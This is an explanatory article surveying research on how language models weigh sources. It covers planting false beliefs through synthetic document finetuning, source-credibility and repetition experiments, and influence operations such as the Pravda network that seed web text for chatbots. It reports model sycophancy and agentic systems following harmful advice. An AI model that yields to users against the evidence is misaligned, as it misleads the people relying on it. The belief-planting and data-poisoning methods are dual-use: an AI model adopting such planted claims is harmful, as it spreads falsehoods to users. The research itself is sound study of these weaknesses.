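Developers could give a model real source labels, because collections of web text usually include each page's address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90 per cent of training. They left it out for the last 10 per cent so that the model would also work without labels. A model trained with labels throughout averaged only 50.3 per cent on ten standard tests given without labels.

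The main comparison used models with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word).

| What came before each document | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7% |
| Nothing, but with 240 billion tokens of text | 56.7% |
| The name of the website | 56.7% |
| A random string for each website | 56.7% |
| A topic of two or three words | 56.6% |
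| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2% |

The model trained on text labelled with website names did as well as an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance. But the labels also helped models of other sizes and models trained on two other collections of text.

The random strings worked as well as the real names, so the model does not need the word "wikipedia" to benefit from the label. Gao and colleagues conclude that labels help mainly by grouping documents, and they offer two possible reasons. The model may learn which groups are useful and give them priority, or it may simply organise what it learns better, without any information about the quality of each group. The result with random strings is consistent with both explanations, because Krasheninnikov's tags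 were also random strings and the model still learned to treat them differently.

Later work fits the second reason a little better. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion. Adding scores for each document's educational quality, or broad labels for topic and format, made no noticeable difference. If models mainly needed to know which documents were good, the quality scores should have helped. But the scores may have been too crude, since *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that labels speed up training only when they are detailed.

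Labels also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to control exactly what each label revealed. Training with labels improved results on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones. The proposed explanation is that a model that has relied on labels is worse at inferring the kind of text from only a few words.

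A label can also change a trained model's answers. Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site, www.factmonster.com, before a set of common-sense questions, and the model's score rose from 54.7 to 60.9 per cent. With the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, it fell to 53.6. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also improved results. The model has evidently learned that different websites contain different kinds of text, but this doesn't show that it trusts some more than others, because a model could imitate an encyclopedia and a message board equally well without believing either. None of the ten tests checked whether the model was less likely to believe a false claim from a website that was often wrong.

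### Planting a false claim

Developers can also create the training documents themselves. In synthetic document finetuning, they have one language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and reports that take some claim for granted, then train another model on them. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, reported that this could insert all but the most implausible claims into a model's beliefs. Developers use the method for more than false claims. Anthropic says that it trains its Claude models partly on synthetic documents that reflect its constitution, a statement of how it wants Claude to behave.

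Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models hold such beliefs. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, mostly in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Another model graded the answers and discarded unclear ones.

One planted claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. Besides asking about cakes, the researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Memorising a sentence about cakes should not, by itself, change a model's answer about maintenance. The trained models generally answered as if the planted claims were true, except for some of the most absurd ones.

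The trained models also kept to the claim under pressure. Slocum and colleagues told them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, but this weakened the planted beliefs only slightly. When another model pointed out contradictions in a four-turn debate, the trained models often argued back, citing details from the synthetic documents. By contrast, models given a claim only in their instructions often gave it up.

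More reasoning made little difference. In tests on another model, Qwen 3, the model changed its answer partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. Slocum and colleagues point out that developers may not have trained the model to question its beliefs, so more capable models may do better. Larger models in their experiments, however, believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

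The result depended heavily on how plausible the claim was. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, and an ordinary probe generally classified planted claims as true. They then planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model and used a stricter method to look for any simple difference between the false claims and real knowledge.

| Kind of false claim | Example | False claims that the stricter probe missed |
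|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | All |
| Event before the end of that training | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | None |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | None |

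The result in the first row is less impressive because the model often found those claims plausible before the researchers planted them. A probe can also detect a difference without the model disbelieving the claims, since the synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web pages do. The model's behaviour is better evidence that it did not fully believe the absurd claims. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

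### Famous names and printed warnings

These models believed a claim more as the number of documents on it rose, with the belief typically appearing somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000. They would have believed less if they had treated the documents as testimony. All 40,000 documents on a claim came from one source, which had invented it, and a hearer who knew this would have counted them as one report. For the more plausible claims, training repeatedly on a smaller set worked just as well. For one of the absurd claims, the share of answers that agreed with it fell from 80 to 50 per cent when the researchers replaced 40,000 different documents with repeats of 2,000.

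Slocum and colleagues also varied how credible the documents looked. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to invented but believable ones, and a third gave no names or credentials. The choice made no real difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents vaguer, so the loss of authority may not be the cause.

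A difference between the experiments may explain why this result seems to contradict that of Krasheninnikov and colleagues. In stage 1 of the experiment with tags, one source was always right and the other always wrong, so a model that distinguished them could predict the answers better. In the synthetic documents, every source agreed, so attending to their credentials would not have helped the model predict anything. After 40,000 documents in agreement, the model may also have believed the claim so strongly that a famous name could add little. Slocum and colleagues didn't test what happens when a famous institution makes a claim and an unknown one denies it.

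In their most striking test, the researchers put a warning at the top of every document. The short version stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also explained which parts were false. Both weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the others. The models understood the warnings and, when asked whether such a document was trustworthy, readily recognised that it was false.

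A person who reads "the following is false: cakes bake at 450 °F" normally learns that cakes don't bake at that temperature. But training rewards a model for predicting the rest of the document, and information about 450 °F helps with that even with the warning. A model can therefore judge a source correctly when asked about it, yet not use that judgement when learning from the source.

In a smaller experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced their random tags with "is" and "is not" and trained a model only on the definitions. Even this ordinary negation had an inconsistent effect on what the model learned. The model did better on the "is" statements than on the "is not" statements when asked for names, but not when asked about things like where a person had lived.

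One kind of warning did work. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a false story was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer believed the story. Perhaps it had learned to give the false answers only when told to pretend. The instruction also contained the whole story, so the model could answer from it without storing the story. But the longer warning also summarised the story, and it failed. The successful version used conversations instead of documents as well, so it is hard to tell what made the difference.

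Training models on general information about synthetic document finetuning didn't protect them from it either. Slocum and colleagues first trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about the method, and these models believed the planted claims as much as the others did. Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to work out that its programmers had written its beliefs into it. These models had been trained on a description of how that is done, but apparently didn't apply it to themselves.

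Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. Some named the planted subject, but they named it about as often when told that they had recently learned something *true*. They named it because they had trained on so much text about it, not because they had detected an error.

### Taking a claim back

Unlike a truth maintenance system, a language model keeps no record of the reasons for its beliefs, but a claim it learns in training can still affect its other beliefs. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives the example of a model that learns of a newly discovered planet and may also become more confident that astronomy textbooks will soon change. If the discovery turns out to be a mistake, the model should also give up its belief about the textbooks.

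These effects have no clear boundary. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The shift in their answers was weaker on questions further from the original subject, but it still affected a separate test of gender bias. Someone trying to undo such training would therefore not have a list of the answers it had changed.

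Telling the model that it has learned something false does little, as the tests of Slocum and colleagues show. Another option is to edit the parameters directly. Some methods find the link between two ideas, such as France and Paris, and replace it with another, such as France and Rome. Slocum and colleagues broke false stories into single statements and tried to plant them with one such method, AlphaEdit. It often changed one aspect of a story but not the others, and giving it many more versions of each statement didn't consistently help. Someone using it to correct a claim would face the same problem if the edit left the old claim's consequences in place.

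Retraining on documents containing the opposite claim works better. Planting a false claim about cakes also removes a true one, and the ordinary probe classified the original true statements as false afterwards. The change extended to oven code and maintenance budgets, so retraining can replace a belief along with many of its consequences. Wang and colleagues used this method to remove dangerous knowledge by training models on incorrect information about hazardous subjects. The models then nearly always gave the incorrect version, even when users tried to get round the models' safeguards.

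If a source turns out to be worthless, the model should go back to what it would have believed without that source, which may be no opinion at all. Training it on documents that assert the opposite goes further, because this replaces the belief instead of withdrawing it. The main tests by Slocum and colleagues do not include the reverse experiment, in which someone plants a claim, trains it away and then repeats the questions about bakery budgets.

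Retraining also works one claim at a time, so the developer has to know which claims came from the bad source. Labels might help. Gao and colleagues mention a method by Khalifa and others (2024) that adds an identifier to each training document, so that developers can trace what the model learned to its source. Without such a record, the developer can remove the source from the training data and train the whole model again, but this is extremely expensive, and the model will still learn the claims if other websites have copied them.

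## How do language models weigh sources that disagree?

A user or a search tool can give a language model new information without retraining it by putting the information in the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it answers. Many assistants look up documents and answer from them, and sometimes the documents disagree. If a civil registry gives a woman's year of birth as 1961 and a social media post gives it as 1964, the model has to choose one, report both or decline to answer.

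Early studies of conflicts between sources paid little attention to who was making each claim. Wan and others (2024), for example, examined how the relevance and style of evidence affect a model's answer. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) varied the source instead.

### Registries, newspapers and usernames

They began with descriptions of 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other things, so that no model could already know the answers. They then changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a company's headquarters, to an equally plausible alternative. The result was 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. They also invented four kinds of source:

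- government agencies, such as the civil registry of a fictional town
- newspapers, such as that town's *Herald*
- people with common American names
- social media users, such as @GrantedMortal7505

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables that differed in one fact, a question about that fact and two possible answers. Models often choose an answer because of its position, so each pair appeared in both orders.

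Suppose a model gives 1961 a probability of 55 per cent when neither table has a source. With the registry's name above the table that says 1961 and a username above the other, the probability rises to 70 per cent. The model's preference for the registry is then 15 points:

preference = P(1961, with sources) − P(1961, without sources)

The subtraction removes any leaning towards 1961 that the model had for other reasons. A "preference" here is only a shift in probability.

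All 13 models favoured a fact with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both facts had sources, the models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both agencies and newspapers above both people and social media users. Agreement between the models' rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.74 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Each model's preferences were also consistent, so one that favoured agencies over newspapers and newspapers over people also favoured agencies over people.

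How strongly a model preferred a source could depend heavily on the alternative. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, a government agency had a 29.6-point advantage over no source but only a 3.4-point advantage over a social media user.

All the models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Personal details mattered little, though most models slightly favoured women, older people and people with academic titles.

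### Asking a model whom it trusts

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without giving them conflicting facts to settle. They compared the replies with the models' earlier behaviour in 195 cases, covering 15 pairs of source types for each of 13 models. The model favoured the same source as before, and more strongly, in 139 cases, and clearly favoured the opposite one in 38. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B were the only models that had sided with younger people over older ones when the facts conflicted, but both rated older people as more credible when asked.

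The models also agreed with each other more when asked directly, with Kendall's W rising from 0.59 to 0.77 across these cases. So a model may give the conventional answer about credibility but still behave unconventionally when sources conflict.

These tests forced the models to choose, so Schuster and colleagues repeated the main test with a third option, "Can't be answered". When neither table has a source, this is the only justified answer. Yet eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10 per cent, and only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than half (59 per cent). Adding the sources made little difference for most models. Eleven of the 13 still ranked the four kinds of source the same way.

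### The same table twice

Schuster and colleagues then set one government agency against social media users and varied how often the users' claim appeared.

| How the prompt presented the users' claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |

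In the first and third versions, every model switched from the agency to social media. In the second, the models stayed with the agency.

A careful hearer would give two independent users more weight than one, whether they were named above one table or two, and would ignore a second copy of the same user's table. The models reacted strongly to the number of tables and only slightly to the number of users behind them. People have a similar weakness, called the illusory truth effect, in which repeating a statement just once makes it seem more accurate.

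Models usually preferred a claim without a source to a sourced claim if the unsourced claim appeared twice. Source names still mattered, since repetition had an even larger effect when neither claim had a source.

Schuster and colleagues tried telling the models to assess the credibility of each source and to ignore simple repetition. This helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. They then retrained Gemma-3-4B with a method that uses two copies of the model:

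1. One copy, the "teacher", stays unchanged. It reads a prompt with two conflicting tables and gives a probability for each answer.
2. The other copy, the "student", reads the same prompt and also a version in which one table appears twice.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's in both cases.

The quantity that training reduces is

0.2 × (gap on the plain prompt) + 0.8 × (gap on the prompt with repetition)

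where each gap measures how far the student's probabilities are from those the teacher gave on the plain prompt. The larger weight pushes the student to answer as if it had read each table once. The smaller one keeps its original preferences in place, and 200 further training steps on the plain prompts alone reinforce them.

The training used 1,500 conflicts about 12 fictional entities, with newspapers and people as sources. The test used the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources, and included an instruction to consider credibility.

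| Gemma-3-4B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of repetition, agency against no source | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Preference for an agency over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Effect of repetition, agency against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| Preference for an agency over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |

In the first comparison, the remedy cut the effect of repetition by 79.2 per cent and kept 72.5 per cent of the original preference. It also worked on kinds of source absent from the training, which suggests the model learned something general about repetition. But Schuster and colleagues tried it on only one small model, with neat tables that a simple program could have checked for duplicates. Documents returned by a search tool usually repeat each other in different words.

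The method also makes a model consistent without making it more accurate, since the student copies the teacher's preferences whether or not they are sensible. Untrained models gave very little weight to a second user without a second table. After the training, the model treated two users with separate tables more like two users sharing one table, so it may undervalue real agreement between witnesses.

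### When the user is wrong

The user is also a source. A model shows factual sycophancy if it gives up a correct answer because the user seems to believe something else. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), earlier experiments by Laban and others found that just asking "are you sure?" changed 46 per cent of answers on average across ten models. The question adds no information about the subject, though it may suggest that the user has doubts.

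Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose that much of sycophancy is ordinary learning from testimony, with too much weight on the user's word. Researchers usually explain sycophancy as a side effect of training on human ratings, because people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Shapira and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that four recent models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna) had answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer, and varied who made it.

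The models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools most often, then the user, then a neutral third party. A tendency to please the user can't fully explain this, because the same claim from anyone else should then have had no effect. When the user backed one wrong answer and a more credible source backed another, the models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

Shapira and colleagues also told the models, in some cases, that only a private grader would see the answer. The models followed the user's mistake about as often as when the user could see it. This is some evidence against flattery, but the researchers told the models in both cases that only factual correctness would count towards the score. That instruction may have removed the reason to flatter the user even when he could see the answer.

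Another experiment included questions on which the model had started out wrong and the claim was right. On average, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78 per cent of the time and a credible source's answer 98 per cent of the time. For Opus 5 the figures were 21 and 27 per cent. Opus 5 gave in to users much less often, but it also ignored most of the credible sources' answers, which a score based only on giving in to users would miss. A good model would rarely adopt unsupported claims and usually adopt well-supported ones, and neither model came close to doing both.

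Experiments on two smaller open-weight models gave more direct evidence of a shared cause. Shapira and colleagues looked for parameters that contributed to sycophancy and set 1,000 of them, out of billions, to zero. The models then gave in to users less often and kept most of their other abilities, but they also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

This explanation fits questions of fact better than requests for advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model it tested gave people more considerations in favour of their view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. That someone leans towards a decision is hardly evidence that more arguments support it than oppose it, so a tendency to please seems a more likely cause of this imbalance.

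### Speakers with something to gain

A hearer should discount a claim if the speaker would have made it whether or not it was true. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared language models with a mathematical model of a hearer who does this. The hearer assumes that a speaker values the outcome of a recommendation as follows:

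value to the speaker = λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's gain)

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The hearer uses the recommendation to infer how good the product is. A kind friend with no commission recommends a product only if it is good, so her recommendation is strong evidence. A selfish stranger who earns $1,000 per sale recommends it either way, so his recommendation has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

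Wu and colleagues varied how close the speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker stood to gain, in scenarios about finance, property and medicine. Ordinary language models' judgements correlated with the ideal hearer's at 0.78 or more and with people's at over 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Models that reason at length before answering did worse, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.72 with the ideal hearer's judgements.

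These scenarios stated the motive and the payment plainly. Wu and colleagues also had the models judge products from 300 sponsored advertisements in YouTube videos, and the correlation between the models' judgments and the ideal hearer's fell below 0.2. Drawing the models' attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives raised it substantially. The models could evidently reason about motives, but often didn't when an advertisement gave them other things to consider.

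*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in newer systems that carry out tasks, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5. The systems had to find a safe download among websites with viruses, pick the best deal among listings that included a scam, or choose the code that would fix a security flaw. GPT-5, instructed to be either helpful or harmful, sent them suggestions. The systems were told that the suggestions came from an outside adviser, but not whether the adviser was meant to help or harm.

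Without advice, each system completed between 67 and 74 per cent of the tasks. Helpful advice raised the average to 91 per cent. Harmful advice lowered it by about 41 percentage points. With only 24 tasks, the figures for any one system are rough, but all six did worse with harmful advice.

Robinson and colleagues then had the systems rate each suggested action from −1 (harmful to the task) to 1 (ideal). The average was −0.47 for the harmful adviser's suggestions and 0.54 for the helpful adviser's. So the systems could generally recognise bad advice when asked to rate it, but they often followed it if they weren't asked for a rating.

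### Reliability or the look of authority?

The ranking that Schuster and colleagues found has two possible explanations. A real civil registry is probably more accurate about dates of birth than a random username, so the models may have learned from their training data which kinds of source tend to be right. Or they may favor official-sounding names regardless of how accurate those sources are. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the invented agencies and users have no track record. Researchers would have to give the models information about the sources' accuracy.

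Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested language models on 5,000 exam questions in English and four Indian languages. They first recorded each model's answer without any hint. Then they added a sentence that attributed a wrong answer to some source, and counted how often a model that had been right switched to that answer.

| Model | Source "correct 20% of the time" | "Correct 50% of the time" | "Correct 90% of the time" | "A subject expert" |
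|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

Switching is not always a mistake, because the models didn't know that the hint was wrong. Suppose a hearer gives her own answer a probability *c* and divides the rest evenly among the other options. A source that is right with probability *r*, and whose errors are also evenly divided, names one of those options. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the source's answer against hers are

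[(1 − *c*) / *c*] × [*r* / (1 − *r*)]

She should therefore switch if *r*, the share of the time the source is right, is greater than *c*, her confidence in her own answer. If the source is right 90 per cent of the time, she should keep her own answer only if she is more than 90 per cent sure of it. The models answered only 43 to 59 per cent of the questions correctly without a hint, so they had little reason to be that sure of many of their answers.

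By this standard, Gemma responded sensibly to the stated accuracy of the sources, and Claude did so to a lesser extent. Qwen's rate was nearly the same whether the source was usually wrong or usually right. GPT-5.4 also made almost no use of the stated accuracy. It resisted all the sources about equally, which can look like caution.

All four models followed the "subject expert" more often than the source that was right 90 per cent of the time, although the expert came with no figures. Qwen did so even though it had ignored the figures altogether, which is consistent with a response to the prestige of the word "expert". For a model that does use the figures, preferring the expert could be reasonable, because the 90 per cent statistic was unverified and described an unnamed source, and experts may do even better. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) likewise found that four models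 conformed more to answers from "human experts" than to answers from other language models, even when the experts were wrong.

A source with no authority can also sway a language model. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026, *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*) told three small models, with two to three billion parameters, that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain answer was right. The professor's supposed opinion had the most influence, but the dog's had about as much as the friend's.

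With two of these models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, they also tested stated accuracy. If a source is right with probability *r* on four-option questions and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random, its report has a likelihood ratio of

*r* ÷ [(1 − *r*) / 3] = 3*r* / (1 − *r*)

At 25 per cent accuracy, which is pure guessing, the ratio is 1 and the hint should have no effect. Below that, the hint should make the suggested answer less likely. Yet both models moved towards the suggested answer at 25 per cent, and even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as zero. Raising the accuracy from 5 to 95 per cent should multiply the hint's effect on the odds by 361. On average, the effect grew by a factor of about 4 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

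The models could move away from an answer, since they did so when a professor said it was *not* right. They apparently failed to work out that an answer must be wrong if its source is always wrong. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the odds of the suggested answer by about half, while a hint from the dog had raised them at least sevenfold. Placing the hint in a quoted passage with a warning not to trust it also reduced the effect without removing it.

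In these experiments, the model read about the source's faults together with the claim. Hey and colleagues tested a harder case, in which people learned that a source was poor only after they had used its claim. Few studies seem to have tested how a language model responds to such a discovery partway through a conversation. A model has one advantage over people, because it can reread the whole conversation before each answer. But the conversation includes its own earlier replies, which may have repeated the claim several times, and the experiments with tables suggest that this repetition could make the model more likely to favour the claim.

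*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether models use a source's record. In each scenario, two sources contradict each other, and the prompt describes how often each one's earlier reports proved correct. The researchers swapped the two records, kept everything else the same and measured how much the model's choices changed. If a model always sided with the source with the better record, its choices would change by 100 percentage points. In separate requests, they asked the model which source had the better record.

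| Model | Correctly names the source with the better record | Change in its choices when the records are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

All six models could tell which source had the better record. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) also reports that most of the models it tested were over 90 per cent accurate at identifying a trustworthy peer from past interactions. Models differ in whether the record affects their answers. GPT-6 Sol followed it every time, while Qwen3.8-27B ignored it.

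A model that ignores sources' records may still use other evidence. In other scenarios, GPT-5.4's choices changed by 70 points depending on whether the reports came from independent observations, and Claude Opus 4.7's changed by 55. GPT-6 Sol's changed by less than one point, perhaps because these scenarios also varied the sources' records and it based its choices on those. Some models relied on features that aren't evidence. For example, Qwen3.5-27B's choices changed by 44 points depending on the order in which the prompt presented the reports.

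The language models in these experiments therefore differed in how well they tracked reliability. For most, a title or a second copy of a table could outweigh better information about accuracy, but a few recent ones closely followed a source's record when the prompt supplied it. A sharper test would give an official registry a poor record and an anonymous user a good one. Outside the laboratory, a web page seldom comes with a count of its past errors, so even a model that uses records well usually has to rely on the source's name.

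Some of the models that ignore records can use them if the prompt tells them how. Zhang and colleagues gave two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models an organised list of the evidence and then added an explicit principle for weighing it. The principle increased the effect of swapping the records by 39 points in one model and 47 in the other. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no comparable improvement.

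## How can a machine's trust be exploited, and what does caution cost?

If a machine judges statements by the name attached to them, anyone who uses a trusted name without permission can mislead it. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a research institute. The institute had papers, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear on it. Its posts reached few people.

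The credibility heuristic assumes that the hearer knows who is speaking, but usually she knows only whose name is on the message. Suppose an expert's statements are true 98 per cent of the time, but 10 per cent of the messages in his name are forgeries, and half of those are false. Then about 93 per cent of the messages in his name are true (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5). The danger is greater than this average suggests, because a forger will save his false statements for the occasions when they benefit him.

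### What proof of identity proves

The hearer could insist on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. In this example, a perfect identity check would raise the figure from 93 to 98 per cent, but no further, because the expert himself is wrong 2 per cent of the time. A signature can show who made a claim but not whether the claim is true, and anyone who steals the key can sign as its owner.

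Knowing a source's identity lets the hearer check its record, which may be a reason for doubt. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded the Foundation to Battle Injustice in 2021. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian news report, the foundation presents itself as a human-rights organisation and is under EU and US sanctions. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) summarises a study he led at the British think tank Demos that tested five language models on the foundation's claims. Of 3,000 answers, 16.6 per cent served the aim of the foundation's operation. Another 30.9 per cent discussed the claims without warning that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate. About half rejected the claims.

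The foundation had used its own name, so an identity check would have found nothing wrong. But in the study, one model, from the French company Mistral, generated the claim that human-rights defenders from the foundation had gathered evidence for a false story about Ukraine's president. Glavcom's *Чат-боти почали поширювати російські фейки про Зеленського*, a Ukrainian report on the study, quotes that answer. It also relays Miller's complaint that AI companies should have noticed the foundation long ago, since it was under sanctions and not hiding. OpenAI replied that its model that Demos had tested was retired and had been available only to developers.

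### Honest speakers with other people's claims

A speaker can be genuine, honest and usually right, and still pass on someone else's falsehood. The heuristic fails here because it assumes that the speaker is competent on the point in question. A newspaper might be right 98 per cent of the time about stories its reporters have checked. If it reprints a claim from an outlet that is right 40 per cent of the time without checking it, the claim is only about 40 per cent likely to be true. A reader who assumes 98 per cent will be far too confident.

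AI assistants can launder claims in this way too. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused a candidate for the US Senate of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the video's falsehoods. Someone who would have ignored an anonymous video might well believe the same claim from an assistant she uses every day.

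It is often hard to tell where an assistant got a claim. In March 2026, fake videos showed two rock stars criticising Armenia's prime minister, and fact-checkers at the Armenian outlet CivilNet exposed them. Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan report in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* that four chatbots, asked months later in three languages whether internationally renowned artists had criticised him, said yes in 11 of 24 answers. The fact-checkers link this to the videos, but their question was much broader than the videos' content, so the answers may have drawn on other sources, reliable or not.

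### One origin, many outlets

A hearer who counts agreement as evidence assumes that the sources are independent. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, gives her reason to doubt this assumption. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and influencers through "seemingly independent websites". They published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. By 2025 the network had 370 sites and published about six million articles, according to Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA*, a Portuguese news report.

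Suppose a site is so unreliable that its claims carry a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, barely better than a coin toss. If 150 such sites copy one another, their combined ratio is still 1.2. A machine that treats them as independent raises 1.2 to the 150th power, gets about 750 billion, and could become certain of almost anything they claim. In the Demos study, an OpenAI model described one of the foundation's false claims as confirmed by many sources, one of which was the foundation itself.

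Several studies have measured how often assistants repeat such claims. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten assistants on claims from the Pravda network (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*) and repeated the test in January 2026. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions about the network's claims. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index tested two models on subjects that the mainstream press hardly covers.

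| Test | Claims | Answers that repeated or supported them |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | From the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | From the Pravda network | 5% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Five from the Pravda network | About half |
| Demos, 2026 | 50 from the foundation | 16.6% |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Contested or false, on little-covered subjects | About 70% |

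The choice of questions probably explains much of the spread in results. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full list, picked obscure questions and counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation as if they had repeated it. The third complaint seems to conflict with the breakdown in The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, which lists separately the 48 per cent of answers that identified the disinformation. The test by Alyukov and colleagues was small and took place on a single day.

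In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, only 34 of 416 answers cited the network, almost all in reply to narrow questions about details the mainstream press had not covered. Four of the 34 used the network's pages to support a false claim. Alyukov and colleagues call a gap in credible coverage a data void, and conclude that these gaps, rather than manipulation, explain the pattern. But planted text would also have the most effect where nothing competes with it, so the pattern fits both explanations. They acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose.

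A void also prevents hearers from treating the lack of a correction as evidence for a claim, as they normally do. If newspapers would expose four out of five false claims on a subject and leave true ones alone, their silence is five times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false. If no newspaper covers the subject, silence is equally likely either way, so it provides no evidence. The same may happen in languages with few fact-checkers. Microsoft's Copilot correctly rejected a rumour about a Danish student's death in Ukraine when journalists asked in English or French, but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovene.

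None of these figures measures how often ordinary users get false answers, because the researchers built their questions around falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) at least compares chatbots with web search. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time, and they left it unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. AI summaries at the top of search pages left it unchallenged more often than the ordinary results. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

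### Text planted where a machine will read it

Treating web pages as a fair sample of what people have written assumes that they were not selected to influence the reader. This holds for a researcher who picks pages at random, but it fails for a machine that reads pages someone has planted for it.

People can plant text for a search tool to find or for a developer to include in training data. A company can react quickly to text that a search tool finds. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions its AI summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped generating summaries for those questions. It is much harder to respond once the text has changed a model's parameters.

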